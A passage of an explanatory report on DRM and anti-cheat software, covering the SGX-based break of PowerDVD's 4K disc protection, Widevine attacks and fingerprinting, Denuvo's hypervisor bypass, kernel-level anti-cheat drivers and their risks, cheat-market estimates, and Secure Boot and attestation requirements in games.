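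Intel issued fixes for Foreshadow and the attacks that followed, but the fixes were slow to reach PCs. SGX treats the operating system as a possible attacker, so Intel could not rely on Windows to install the fixes and distributed them through motherboard firmware. Van Schaik and colleagues examined every firmware update they could find from six manufacturers. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to supply a fix for half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures assume every fixable product eventually got a fix, and many owners never install firmware updates.

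CyberLink accepted PCs with known flaws, at some risk to its keys, even though Intel's reply marked those PCs as out of date. Rejecting them would have lost it many paying customers.

Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow to extract the attestation key from one unpatched processor. They copied PowerDVD's enclave code out of SGX, ran it as an ordinary program and used the key to sign a false report that it was running inside SGX. CyberLink's server accepted the report and supplied the AACS2 keys. The researchers used these keys to play an unmodified 4K disc in VLC, an open-source player, on a Linux computer without SGX.

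The researchers considered AACS2 itself well designed and attributed the break to its reliance on SGX. CyberLink had also made the mistake of shipping PowerDVD with what appeared to be an internal test file, which contained the secret AACS2 algorithm with no encryption or obfuscation. The break probably had little effect on piracy, since copies of 4K films had been circulating since 2017 through other breaks.

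The study also suggests that AACS LA rarely revokes keys. The researchers compared the revocation lists on several 4K discs and found 45 newly revoked device keys between two versions and a block of 1,000 in a later one. They advised CyberLink to divide its customers into small groups with different keys, so that AACS LA could trace a leak to one group and revoke only that group's keys. On the project's website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, they said they expected PowerDVD to keep accepting unpatched PCs.

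The study also examined Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions that stored the same master key in every participant's enclave. In August 2022 another SGX flaw became public, but Intel's service continued to report vulnerable machines as trusted for months. The researchers joined the network with one of these machines and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began. Changing the encryption, as a film studio can do for its next disc, would not make those old transactions private again.

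### Discs that newer PCs cannot play

Intel removed SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation. Intel acknowledges on a support page that PCs with these processors cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Brinkmann reported the change in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (January 2022). People who replaced an old PC with one of these could no longer play discs they had bought unless they kept the old machine or bought a separate player.

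In 2023 CyberLink announced that the latest versions of PowerDVD would stop playing 4K discs after October, even on PCs with the right processor, because it was ending online authentication. The change took playback away from customers who had bought the discs, a supported PC and the licensed software.

### Widevine and the identity of the viewer

Streaming services, unlike disc publishers, can change how they protect a film after releasing it. Many of them use Widevine, a DRM system owned by Google and built into Android and most major browsers. Its strongest level, L1, decrypts and processes the video inside a trusted execution environment. The weakest, L3, runs entirely in ordinary software and hides its keys by obfuscation. Services usually send their best picture quality only to L1 devices, so an attacker who breaks L3 gets a lower-quality copy.

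Researchers have broken both common levels. In January 2019 David Buchanan announced that he had defeated L3 in a few evenings by causing errors in its hidden calculations and comparing the results. Qi Zhao's *Wideshears* (2021) described how to break L1 through flaws in the protected environment of a Qualcomm phone chip. Google and Qualcomm could correct these flaws in supported devices, but streaming services face the same choice as CyberLink. Patat, Sabt and Fouque found in *WideLeak* (2022) that several major services still sent films to an Android phone that no longer received security updates. They recovered unprotected copies at low resolution.

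Widevine's defences also create a privacy problem. A server must be able to tell devices apart to give each one its own licence and refuse those that are compromised. Browsers communicate with Widevine through a web standard called Encrypted Media Extensions, whose guidelines are supposed to prevent websites from tracking people this way. *Your DRM Can Watch You Too* (2023) compared browsers' behaviour with the guidelines by reverse-engineering the messages that Widevine exchanges.

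The study found that browsers had not applied some important recommendations. On Android, a website could use Widevine's messages to fingerprint users of browsers, including Firefox, that did not turn on Widevine's privacy mode. The researchers built a tool, EME Track, to demonstrate this. Deleting cookies does not change the device's identity, so this fingerprinting can be harder to escape than ordinary tracking.

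SGX's attestation reports could prove that a processor was genuine without revealing which one it was. Revocation slowed attestation, however, because each processor had to prove separately that it was not any of the revoked ones. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that publishing the keys of about 720,000 compromised processors, at an estimated cost of $36 million, would make a single attestation take about an hour for every machine in the same group.

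### Denuvo and the first weeks of a game

Game publishers can accept shorter-lived copy protection than film studios can. A studio may sell the same film for decades, to cinemas, disc buyers, broadcasters and streaming services, and an unprotected copy competes with all of those sales. Most PC games earn much of their money soon after release, so protection that fails after three months may still have achieved nearly everything the publisher wanted.

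Denuvo, which first appeared in 2014 and now belongs to the security company Irdeto, is the best-known copy protection for PC games. The first time a protected game runs, it sends a description of the PC to a server and receives a licence that works only on that PC. Denuvo also rewrites selected parts of the game's code so that they are very hard to read and depend on the licence and details of the hardware. A copy moved to another PC lacks the right values and won't run. A cracker has to find and repair all of these parts, then largely start again with the next game.

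William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what this delay is worth. His sample, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, was 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the largest PC games shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Steam does not publish sales, so he used player counts and the number of user reviews instead. He compared cracked games with uncracked games of the same age.

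The comparison is fair only if crackers don't break the most promising games first. Volckmann argued that the timing of cracks was close to random, and Heise's *Games* reports that more expensive or better-reviewed games were not cracked sooner. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week cost a game about 20 percent of its revenue, while one after six weeks cost about 5 percent. These figures imply that the loss halves roughly every three weeks. If that continued, a crack after 12 weeks would cost a little over 1 percent.

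Slashdot reports an average loss of 19 percent, while Heise reports a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent over the first 12 weeks. The study relies on reviews and player counts, which may not track sales closely and might change if a crack draws attention to a game. Every game in the sample used Denuvo, so the study cannot count customers who refused to buy any of them because of it. It also excludes games whose publishers decided that protection was not worth paying for. Even so, it provides much better evidence than the industry's usual method of treating each pirated copy as a lost sale.

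### What happens to sales when publishers remove DRM

Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after 12 weeks "with minimal losses" and might gain some customers who strongly dislike it. Many publishers remove it from older games. However, his conclusion about removal is a prediction, because he measured the effect of cracks rather than official removals, which usually give honest customers a better product.

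Recorded music offers a more direct test of how DRM affects sales. The four major record companies dropped DRM from downloads at different times between 2007 and 2009, which let Laurina Zhang compare album sales before and after the change. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018), she found that digital sales rose by about 10 percent. Sales of less popular albums rose by about 30 percent, while sales of the best-selling ones did not rise.

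She attributes this to sharing helping people discover music they would not otherwise have heard, which matters less for albums that are already famous. The result may not carry over to new games. Record companies were selling large catalogues of old albums that were already available without DRM on CD, whereas the publisher of a heavily advertised new game needs less help getting it discovered and has more early revenue at risk. Still, both studies suggest that DRM on older works earns very little.

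### Running the game above a hypervisor

In early 2026, a new method cut the delay in bypassing Denuvo from weeks to hours. Denuvo relies on information about the PC from the processor and operating system. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates As Hackers Crack Denuvo* explains that the bypass runs a hypervisor beneath the operating system to intercept Denuvo's requests and return the values needed to pass its checks. The protection stays in the game but accepts the copy as legitimate. Twenty years earlier, King and colleagues had used the same advantage, control from a lower layer, against security software.

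TechSpot reported that pirates had bypassed the protection on major releases such as *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours, and were working rapidly through older games. In April, DSOGaming reported a bypass for *Pragmata* the day before the game's official release. Conventional cracking still took much longer. According to Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End?*, a cracker known as voices38 needed just over a month to remove the protection from *Resident Evil Requiem*, the first 2026 game to lose it entirely.

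Conventional cracking is slower than the hypervisor bypass but still matters because it exposes users to less risk. A cracker changes the game once, and everyone else can run the result. The bypass requires each user to weaken Windows's protections and load an unsigned driver, which then has more power over the PC than Windows itself. Irdeto warned about the danger, and Tom's Hardware agreed in *Denuvo has been broken, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses* that the company had a valid point this time. Some people who would use an ordinary crack will not take that risk, so Volckmann's 20 percent may overstate the loss from a bypass on release day, which nobody has yet measured.

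Irdeto said it was working on a countermeasure that would neither slow games down nor move Denuvo deeper into the operating system. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* suggests that Denuvo could look for signs of a hypervisor, such as unusual delays, but would then have to distinguish a pirate's hypervisor from the one Windows uses. FitGirl, who distributes pirated games, expected Irdeto to require a new licence from the server every day. That would inconvenience paying customers who play offline, and TweakTown thought pirates might still get around it.

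## Anti-cheat software moves into the kernel, 2013 to 2024

Irdeto said in 2026 that it would not move Denuvo deeper into the operating system. Companies that protect online games from cheats had made that move years earlier. They already had one advantage over film studios, because during a match the publisher's server can calculate the state of the game itself and reject impossible requests from a player's PC, such as casting a spell again too soon.

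A server can't prevent cheats that use information the PC needs to run the game. In a shooter, the PC must receive opponents' positions slightly before the opponents come into view, or they would appear late. A wallhack reads those positions from the game's memory and shows opponents through walls. An aimbot aims the player's gun, and modern ones imitate human movement to avoid suspicion. In the strategy game League of Legends, most cheaters use scripts, which cast and dodge spells faster than a person can. Publishers need their own software on the player's PC to find such programs.

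### Why both sides moved into the kernel

Anti-cheat programs originally ran as ordinary applications. They looked for known cheats, altered game files and debuggers, which let someone pause a program and inspect its memory. A cheat in the kernel can defeat all of these checks by changing what Windows reports to the anti-cheat program. Riot Games' */dev/null*, a post that prepared players for the company's first kernel driver, said cheat makers were getting into the kernel by exploiting flawed drivers or corrupting Windows's signature check. Many cheats therefore had more privileges than Riot's anti-cheat software. Riot added that several other anti-cheat companies already used kernel drivers.

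Its own driver gives an anti-cheat company the same view of the machine as the cheat. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company also has an advantage, because Microsoft signs its driver while the cheat maker has to get past the signature check. Commercial cheats must also work on the ordinary PCs of thousands of customers, so sellers can't require a modified copy of Windows. These limits make a cheat seller a weaker attacker than the man-at-the-end attacker of security theory.

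### What four anti-cheat systems do

In *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, Dorner and Klausner (2024) examined four widely used anti-cheat systems. Vendors publish few details, so the paper relied on what security researchers and cheat developers had worked out.

| System | Maker | Example games | When the driver starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattlEye | German company of the same name | Rainbow Six Siege, PUBG | With the game |
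| Easy Anti-Cheat | Epic Games | Fortnite, Apex Legends | With the game |
| FACEIT Anti-Cheat | FACEIT, a platform for competitive matches | Counter-Strike | With Windows |
| Vanguard | Riot Games | Valorant, League of Legends | With Windows |

All four inspect running programs and loaded drivers for software that might interfere with the game. If they find a driver with a known flaw, most of them block it or stop the game. BattlEye also checks whether the PC has an open connection to a known cheat seller. Paid cheats often contact the seller's server to confirm that the customer has paid, because people also pirate cheats.

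The drivers also guard the game's memory. A program's code normally comes from a file on disk, so executable memory that matches no such file may contain an injected cheat. BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat search for such memory and compare it with patterns from known cheats. Windows can notify a driver when one program asks for access to another, which lets the driver reduce the access before the program receives it. Vanguard goes further by hiding parts of the game's memory. Whenever the processor switches tasks, it makes sure only approved tasks can reach those parts.

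Banning an account does little if a new one is cheap. In April 2024, the Riot developer mirageofpenguins wrote in */dev* that a ready-made League of Legends account cost about $2. Riot had once reinstated banned players who wrote an apology, but it had to ban 91 percent of those accounts again within six months. To keep banned players from returning on new accounts, anti-cheat systems combine serial numbers from disks, network cards and other parts into an identifier for the whole machine, and block that machine under any account. Owners can falsify many of these numbers with enough effort. Riot requires a TPM on Windows 11 partly because the chip's identity is much harder to change.

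Finally, the software reports to a server. BattlEye's server can send new checks to a PC during a match and request more information about a suspicious player. Easy Anti-Cheat sends details of the loaded drivers even when it has detected nothing suspicious. FACEIT usually waits up to a week before banning a cheater, so the cheat's developer can't tell which action was detected.

### Why Vanguard starts with Windows

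When Riot released Valorant in 2020, Vanguard, its anti-cheat driver, loaded with Windows and stayed loaded even if the player never opened the game. This addressed a problem that its developers call "Who Loads First?" A cheat that enters the kernel before the anti-cheat driver can hide from everything that loads later. If Vanguard has been running since start-up, it can confirm that no driver it would have blocked has loaded since then. A player who switches it off must restart the PC before playing again. Riot has since developed an on-demand mode.

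Secret club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* compares loading an anti-cheat driver at boot to monitoring a package from the factory to the customer's door, because an inspection on arrival may miss careful tampering. But Vanguard can't observe what happened before it loaded, and Microsoft lets certified antivirus drivers load earlier. A cheat in the firmware, or in a hypervisor that starts before Windows, would have the same advantage over Vanguard that kernel cheats had over ordinary programs.

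According to a second */dev* post by mirageofpenguins, from the summer of 2024, Vanguard blocks drivers with known flaws and drivers that cheat makers have signed by posing as legitimate companies. It also blocks some older drivers because cheaters have stolen many old signing certificates. In 2020 Vanguard disabled a driver that controlled the lighting on some keyboards, which cheaters had used to load their own code. Riot kept blocking it until the manufacturer supplied a new version. Microsoft is reluctant to disable customers' hardware in this way, but Riot could tell players to choose between the old driver and the game.

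A faulty driver that loads every time a PC starts can prevent the PC from starting. Riot says Vanguard's driver avoids the cause of the CrowdStrike crashes because it reads no changeable configuration as it loads. The driver also records whether its last start succeeded. If that start failed, the driver exits and waits for an update.

Vanguard also shut out people who played League of Legends on Linux, which Riot had never officially supported. Riot said it did this because Linux gives a program too little evidence about the kernel's state. Riot counted just over 800 Linux players on a single day and decided that admitting them was not worth the risk.

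### Ways around the driver

Most cheat makers kept trying to reach the kernel. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* reports that they commonly do so by exploiting vulnerable drivers. Anti-cheat companies respond by keeping their own lists of these drivers.

Some cheats use a hypervisor that runs beneath Windows. Collins and colleagues think that running the whole game inside a virtual machine is impractical on standard hardware, because modern games need direct access to a powerful graphics card. A small hypervisor that leaves the graphics card alone avoids this problem. Anti-cheat drivers look for signs of a hypervisor, and both Easy Anti-Cheat and FACEIT refuse to run in a virtual machine. Like Denuvo, anti-cheat drivers have to distinguish a cheat's hypervisor from the one that Windows uses for its own security.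 When Dorner and Klausner studied FACEIT, it dealt with this by requiring players to turn off the Windows hypervisor.

A cheat that uses a DMA device runs nothing on the gaming PC. The player installs an expansion card that reads the game's memory directly and sends the data to a second computer, which works out where the opponents are. The anti-cheat driver can scan every program on the gaming PC without finding the cheat. Riot described such devices before Valorant's release. A driver can look for suspicious cards, but each card supplies its own identification, which its maker can set to match a harmless device. A correctly configured IOMMU is a stronger defence.

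Other cheats don't read the game's memory. A second computer can analyse the picture the game sends to the screen and return mouse movements as if the player had made them. This is enough for an aimbot, but it can't reveal an opponent behind a wall, who isn't in the picture. Anti-cheat software on the player's PC then has little to detect except an input device that may look like an ordinary mouse. Publishers can still compare the player's movements with those of other people on the server, and cheat makers respond by making the aim less perfect. mirageofpenguins reports that screen-reading cheats in League of Legends perform worse than the ones they replaced.

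Hardware cheats raise m in the earlier cost formula, because each cheater has to buy and set up equipment. A kernel driver can therefore be useful even if it never detects a DMA device, because it forces some people to choose between playing honestly and paying for hardware.

### How strong defences affect the price of cheats

Collins and colleagues tested whether better anti-cheat software makes cheating more expensive. They took the 13 most popular competitive PC shooters and excluded two that they could not compare fairly with the others. In late 2023 they ran 14 small experiments on each of the remaining 11, such as altering the game's files, injecting code, attaching a debugger and trying to get a driver past the checks. They ranked the games by what their software detected or prevented and how severely it responded. They also collected cheat prices from 21 websites, and for 37 days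 they monitored status pages on nine sites where sellers report whether a cheat is working.

| Rank | Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average time cheats were available | Cheats monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 50% | 17 |
| 2 | Fortnite | Kernel | 70% | 29 |
| 3 | Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 88% | 9 |
| 4 | Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83% | 16 |
| 5 | The Finals | Kernel | 83% | 17 |
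| 6 | Overwatch 2 | Ordinary program | 74% | 10 |
| 7 | Apex Legends | Kernel | 77% | 25 |
| 8 | Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 72% | 15 |
| 9= | Counter-Strike 2 | Ordinary program | 86% | 11 |
| 9= | Team Fortress 2 | Ordinary program | 100% | 1 |
| 11 | Battlefield 1 | Mainly on the server | 98% | 3 |

Cheats were on sale for every game studied, including Valorant, but they tended to cost more for games with stronger defences. The correlation between defences and average cheat price was 0.948, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Cheats for well-protected games were also out of service more often, with a correlation of −0.765 between defences and availability. A game's popularity was almost unrelated to the price of its cheats.

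With only 11 games, a correlation must be above about 0.6 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and both do. But the table shows that the correlation with availability comes from the games at the top and bottom. Among the games ranked third to eighth, the better-protected ones generally had cheats available more often. The sellers also write the status pages themselves, and they have a reason to exaggerate how well their products work.

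The price result is stronger, though it uses one average per game because variation between websites obscured the pattern. A high price may reflect the cost of overcoming a strong defence, as Collins and colleagues suggest, or weak competition among sellers. Either way, cheaters pay more. But prices don't show how many people cheat, and the researchers did not measure cheating in matches. They also left out hardware cheats and most server-side detection. If Vanguard pushed some Valorant cheaters towards DMA devices, the study would not count them.

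The study doesn't show that a kernel driver is sufficient or always necessary. Warzone's driver detected none of the experiments that involved the kernel. Overwatch 2 had no driver but ranked above two games that had one. Blizzard, which makes Overwatch 2, compensated in part by banning accounts for lighter offences and requiring a new phone number for each replacement account.

To estimate the size of the market, Collins and colleagues used this formula for each of 80 websites, mostly in Europe and North America:

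monthly revenue = average monthly price × monthly visits × share of visitors who buy

They had no sales records for most websites, so they assumed that between 0.7 and 4 percent of visits led to a purchase, a common range for online shops. One site, Veteran Cheats, had about 45,500 visits a month and an average price of $128, which implies between 318 and 1,818 customers and between $41,000 and $233,000 in sales a month. They estimated that all 80 sites together sell $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, to between 30,000 and 174,000 customers a month.

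The upper figure is almost six times the lower one because the assumed share of buyers varies that much. The researchers' one good check came from payment records that the game company Bungie obtained in a lawsuit. Veteran Cheats had sold 5,848 cheats for Destiny 2 in 19 months, while the formula gave at most 3,699. The true market may therefore be larger than the estimate, which also excludes Asian websites, private sales and free cheats.

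Lawsuits have done little to shrink the market for cheats. Blizzard won $8 million from the cheat seller Bossland, which closed. Bungie won $6.7 million from another seller, but the websites it sued were still selling cheats when Collins and colleagues checked.

### Riot's figures for League of Legends

Riot added Vanguard to League of Legends in May 2024, replacing an anti-cheat system that had no driver. In the months before, according to mirageofpenguins, up to 1 in 15 games worldwide had included someone using scripts or a bot, a program that plays whole matches to build up accounts for sale. In some regions it was 1 in 5. About three months after the change, Riot reported the following:

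| Measure | Before Vanguard | After Vanguard |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked games with at least one scripter | At least 1% for nearly four years | 0.5% |
| Hours played by bots each day | More than 1 million | Fewer than 5,000 |
| Games a cheater completes before a ban | More than 45 | Fewer than 10 |

The figures of 1 game in 15 and 1 game in 200 can't be compared directly to measure the change in cheating. The first includes bots, while the second covers only scripters in ranked games, where players compete for position. Ten people play in a normal match, so 1 affected game in 200 means that roughly 1 player in 2,000 was using a script.

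The fall in botting is the most convincing result. Many bots ran in virtual machines, which Vanguard rejects, and a PC without Vanguard can't connect to the server. Bots are also easy to recognise from how they play. Scripters are harder to count because Riot can include only those it detects, and it replaced its detection system at the same time as its defences. Any script that Vanguard misses makes scripting appear rarer than it is. Riot also found that the characters most popular with scripters were winning slightly less often, a measure that doesn't depend on detecting individual cheaters. But Riot had also changed the game's balance in the same period, which mirageofpenguins acknowledges could explain part of the fall.

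Riot had banned more than 175,000 accounts for cheating by then. This number alone is not enough to show whether cheating was rising or falling, because bans increase both when more people cheat and when detection improves. Riot's ban totals also depend on its schedule. It banned 35,000 scripters in two days in July, after its anti-cheat team returned from holiday.

Riot reports that fewer than 1 ban in 10,000 was a false positive, which would be fewer than 18 accounts out of 175,000. Riot counts a ban as a false positive only if it later reversed the ban, so an innocent player who failed to persuade the company is still counted as a cheater. It also excludes bans on people whose accounts were stolen and used to cheat, or who bought or borrowed a PC that Riot had already banned. Riot reverses some of those bans but puts them in separate categories.

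### What a review of the research adds

In *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating*, Alangari and Alharbi (2025) rate kernel drivers very high for effectiveness, server-side analysis high but slow to act, and ordinary software on the player's PC low. They also rate kernel drivers as the greatest risk to privacy and stability. They recommend that publishers combine several methods and put most of their effort into detecting unusual play on the server.

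The ratings are reasonable summaries, but the evidence for them is thin. Alangari and Alharbi list five databases as sources but describe searching only one. They limit studies to 2019 or later but rely on several older papers. They also write that a driver like Vanguard makes entry "nearly impossible for sophisticated attackers", citing Dorner and Klausner, who did not test how well any of the systems stopped cheats. Collins and colleagues did test this and found 17 Valorant cheats on nine websites.

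The figures for server-side detection need similar caution. One study in the review detected aimbots in Counter-Strike with 98.9 percent accuracy from mouse and keyboard data. Suppose 1 player in 100 uses an aimbot and a detector is 98.9 percent accurate for both cheaters and honest players. Among 10,000 players, it would flag about 99 cheaters and about 109 honest players. A publisher can use such a detector to choose whom to investigate, but not to issue automatic bans.

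### ESEA's hidden Bitcoin miner

In 2013, ESEA, a league for competitive video game players, required members to install its anti-cheat program. That spring, some members noticed that their graphics cards were working hard while their PCs were idle. The program had been using the cards to mine Bitcoin, which means earning the digital currency by doing calculations. ESEA said an employee had done this without permission.

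New Jersey's attorney general alleged that the mining had affected about 14,000 computers and earned about $3,500, and that the software could monitor members' PCs when they weren't using the service. In November 2013, ESEA agreed to a $1 million settlement, most of it suspended, without admitting the allegations.

Mining doesn't require kernel privileges. Secret club's author, who disclosed taking part in Riot's bug bounty, argues on similar grounds that critics exaggerate how much a driver affects privacy, because ordinary programs can already steal saved passwords and record keystrokes. Riot also says that its driver gives it no new ability to spy. Both are largely right about a company that wants to misuse its own software. An honest but careless company poses a different danger, because a flaw in an anti-cheat driver can let an attacker take over the entire system, as Rutgers University's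 *Part 1* explains.

### Seven tests for a rootkit

Players have often called kernel-level anti-cheat a rootkit, the word Russinovich used for Sony BMG's software. Dorner and Klausner tried to make the charge precise. They gave each system one point for every feature below that it shared with rootkits, and called it rootkit-like if it scored four or more.

| Feature | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard |
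|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evades inspection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses virtualisation or similar methods to disguise its code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starts with or before the operating system | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allows remote access or control | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sends information from the PC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates network traffic | No | No | No | No |
| Is hard to remove | No | No | Yes | No |
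| Score | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

By this measure, FACEIT and Vanguard are rootkit-like and the other two are not. FACEIT also ties with Flame, espionage malware from 2012 that the researchers scored for comparison. The tie shows a weakness in the method, which counts all features equally. Disguising code, which is common in commercial software, earns the same point as sending private information from the PC. The method also ignores whether the user knowingly installed the software and what the software does with its powers.

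Some scores are also debatable. FACEIT gets a point for being hard to remove because the company gave no clear instructions, although the normal Windows menu can uninstall it. Riot can disable or uninstall Vanguard remotely, but the researchers did not count this as remote access. The separate findings are therefore more informative than the total scores.

Most seriously, FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the kernel's code checks. This let its anti-cheat inspect Windows more closely, but left the PC with less protection against malware, even when the player was not playing. FACEIT also required Secure Boot and a TPM, so it strengthened some of the PC's defences and weakened others to suit its own software.

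### Consent, secrecy and outside checks

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get informed consent before its software reads information from a user's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. According to Alangari and Alharbi, the legal scholar Greidanus argues that checking the game's own memory may qualify as necessary, but that inspecting other programs, taking screenshots or reading the PC's record of recent internet addresses generally does not. He found that most games' privacy policies described their anti-cheat software only vaguely and did not mention kernel drivers or scans of other programs.

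This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, and vendors could reply that a fair match is the service players request. Consent is difficult for vendors in any case, because players can't give informed consent to secret checks, and publishing the checks would help cheat makers avoid them. Vendors could still disclose what kinds of data they collect and when the driver runs without revealing how they recognise a cheat.

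Riot has disclosed more about its anti-cheat software than most companies have. In *A Message About Vanguard From Our Security & Privacy Teams*, Hymes, Hillick and colleagues (2020) said that the driver itself sends no information to Riot and that players can uninstall it at any time, though they then can't play Valorant. They also said that Vanguard collected no more personal information than Riot's previous system, and that experts inside and outside the company had reviewed Vanguard. Some players worried about where their data went because the Chinese company Tencent owns Riot. In 2024, mirageofpenguins replied that anti-cheat data had never left Riot and that Riot did not share Vanguard's code with Tencent.

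Riot also pays researchers who report security flaws. By 2020 its bug bounty had paid almost $2 million over six years, and Riot then offered higher rewards for flaws in Vanguard. The bounty gives skilled outsiders a reason to look for dangerous mistakes, but it is less useful against deliberate misuse, such as ESEA's mining. Dorner and Klausner say the programme is one reason so little information about Vanguard is public. Hymes and colleagues did not name the outside reviewers or include their findings in the message, so players had to rely on Riot's account of what the reviewers concluded.

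### Anti-cheat drivers in other people's attacks

A flawed anti-cheat driver can endanger people who have never played the game. In September 2016, Capcom added a driver to Street Fighter V to stop players from altering it. The driver let any other program run code with full kernel privileges. Capcom withdrew the update within days, but attackers could still install saved copies of the signed driver on other computers.

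Genshin Impact, released by the Chinese company miHoYo in September 2020, came with an anti-cheat driver that could shut down other programs and read their memory. Within weeks, researchers showed that other software could use the driver to do both. In August 2022, the security company Trend Micro reported that a ransomware attacker had used it to switch off a victim's antivirus software. The attacker brought a copy of the driver, so the victim didn't need to have the game. Early in 2026, Fortinet, another security company, reported that the ransomware gang Interlock had done much the same with a driver from the game Tower of Fantasy.

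Neither uninstalling the game nor banning games from a company's PCs protects against this. Some of the harm from anti-cheat driver makers' mistakes therefore falls on people who don't use their software.

Good anti-cheat software can also prevent such attacks. *Watching the Watchers*, a conference talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025), proposed to explain why a computer is almost never as secure as when its owner is playing Fortnite. The abstract, published by Thinkst, says that anti-cheat systems commonly deal with methods that ransomware gangs and spies also use, and claims that Fortnite would have stopped some real attacks if the victims had been playing it. Fortnite's protection ends when the player closes the game, whereas Vanguard loads with Windows, which many players had objected to, and so keeps blocking flawed drivers for as long as the PC is on.

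## Games and apps that check the whole machine remotely, 2024 to 2026

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a new data file for Falcon, a product that monitors company computers for signs of attack. Falcon includes a kernel driver, which starts with Windows and takes its detection rules from such files. A rule in the new file compared 21 values, but the driver's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st place, so CrowdStrike had not noticed the mismatch. When the driver tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of a list, at an invalid memory address.

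Windows closes an ordinary program that makes this mistake, but it halts the whole machine when a driver does, because a fault in the kernel could damage anything. Many PCs crashed again each time they restarted, since the driver loaded before anyone could fix the problem. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and on encrypted ones they first needed the BitLocker recovery password.

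Microsoft then began to move other companies' security code out of the kernel. It met the main security vendors in September 2024, and in June 2025 it announced a trial version of Windows in which antivirus products could run as ordinary programs. It still allowed those products to run code in the kernel. Microsoft has said that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission requires it to give other companies' security products the same access to Windows as its own.

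Leaving the kernel is harder for anti-cheat companies than for antivirus companies. A computer's owner usually wants antivirus software to get accurate information from Windows, but a cheater may have altered the kernel to give anti-cheat software false information. A game that gives up its kernel driver, or runs it less often, needs other evidence about the state of the kernel, and remote attestation can supply some of it. Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender System Guard runtime attestation* (2018) listed anti-cheat and banking apps among the possible uses.

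### Secure Boot becomes a condition of play

Electronic Arts released the shooter Battlefield 6 in October 2025. Its anti-cheat system, Javelin, has a kernel driver and requires Secure Boot. TechSpot's *Battlefield 6 anti-cheat system requires Secure Boot* (2025) noted that this ruled out Linux and the Steam Deck, a handheld PC that ships with Valve's own version of Linux. Activision's Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, released in November, required both Secure Boot and a TPM.

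A game can check through Windows whether Secure Boot is on, but a cheat in the kernel can falsify the result. Black Ops 7 therefore adds remote attestation. According to Sims, in *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud*, a Microsoft server checks the TPM's record of how the PC started. Sims worried that PCs would contact Microsoft at every start and that harmless software might fail the check. He also saw a possible benefit in attestation, which needs no kernel access and might eventually replace more intrusive methods.

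The publishers have reported good results, but their figures are hard to interpret because they cannot count the cheats they failed to detect. EA said Javelin had blocked 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper with it in the first two days of Battlefield 6's public test. Cheaters still appeared in matches, and EA's anti-cheat team told players that Secure Boot was not a complete solution. Activision said that fewer than 1 percent of cheating attempts in the Black Ops 7 test had reached a match.

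EA's figures for Javelin across its games are no clearer. Tom's Hardware's *Battlefield 6's Javelin anti-cheat Secure Boot requirement could kill its Steam Deck* reports 33 million blocked attempts on 2.2 billion PCs, but the second figure is so large that it probably counts playing sessions, not machines. EA also said that Javelin had halved the share of Battlefield 2042 matches with cheaters, and that its bans were 99 percent accurate. If that means 1 ban in 100 is wrong, the error rate is 100 times the 1 in 10,000 that Riot reports for Vanguard, although the companies may define errors differently. No publisher has released a comparison of the same game with and without Secure Boot, so how much Secure Boot contributes is unknown.

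Publishers benefit commercially from the requirement because it helps them ban PCs as well as accounts. PC Gamer's *Highguard requires Secure Boot and Easy Anti-Cheat to run* describes such measures as especially useful for free games.

In October 2025, Riot started requiring Secure Boot, a TPM and memory integrity from certain League of Legends accounts, according to Mein-MMO's *LoL introduces controversial features* (2025). Players generally saw the requirement only if Riot already had some reason to suspect them.

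### The IOMMU that did not start properly

In December 2025, Riot disclosed that some motherboards from ASUS, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock had a flaw in their defence against DMA devices. The firmware reported the protection as switched on, both in its settings and to Windows, but had not started the IOMMU properly. As a result, an expansion card could read and write memory for a short time during start-up. Such a card could plant a cheat before Windows or Vanguard had loaded.

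The flaw shows that checking a PC's settings does not confirm that its protections are working. The player had turned on the right option, and the game received an accurate copy of the status the firmware reported, but the protection was missing. A thief or spy with brief access to the machine could have used the same flaw, so fixing it also helped people who never play Riot's games.

The manufacturers issued firmware updates, and Riot began requiring them for players whose systems looked suspicious. It also considered extending the rule to everyone in Valorant's highest ranks. *Riot Games is making an anti-cheat change* warned that the requirement could be rough on older PCs. Manufacturers may no longer supply updates for these PCs, and owners can't fix the firmware without them.

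### Vanguard gets an off switch

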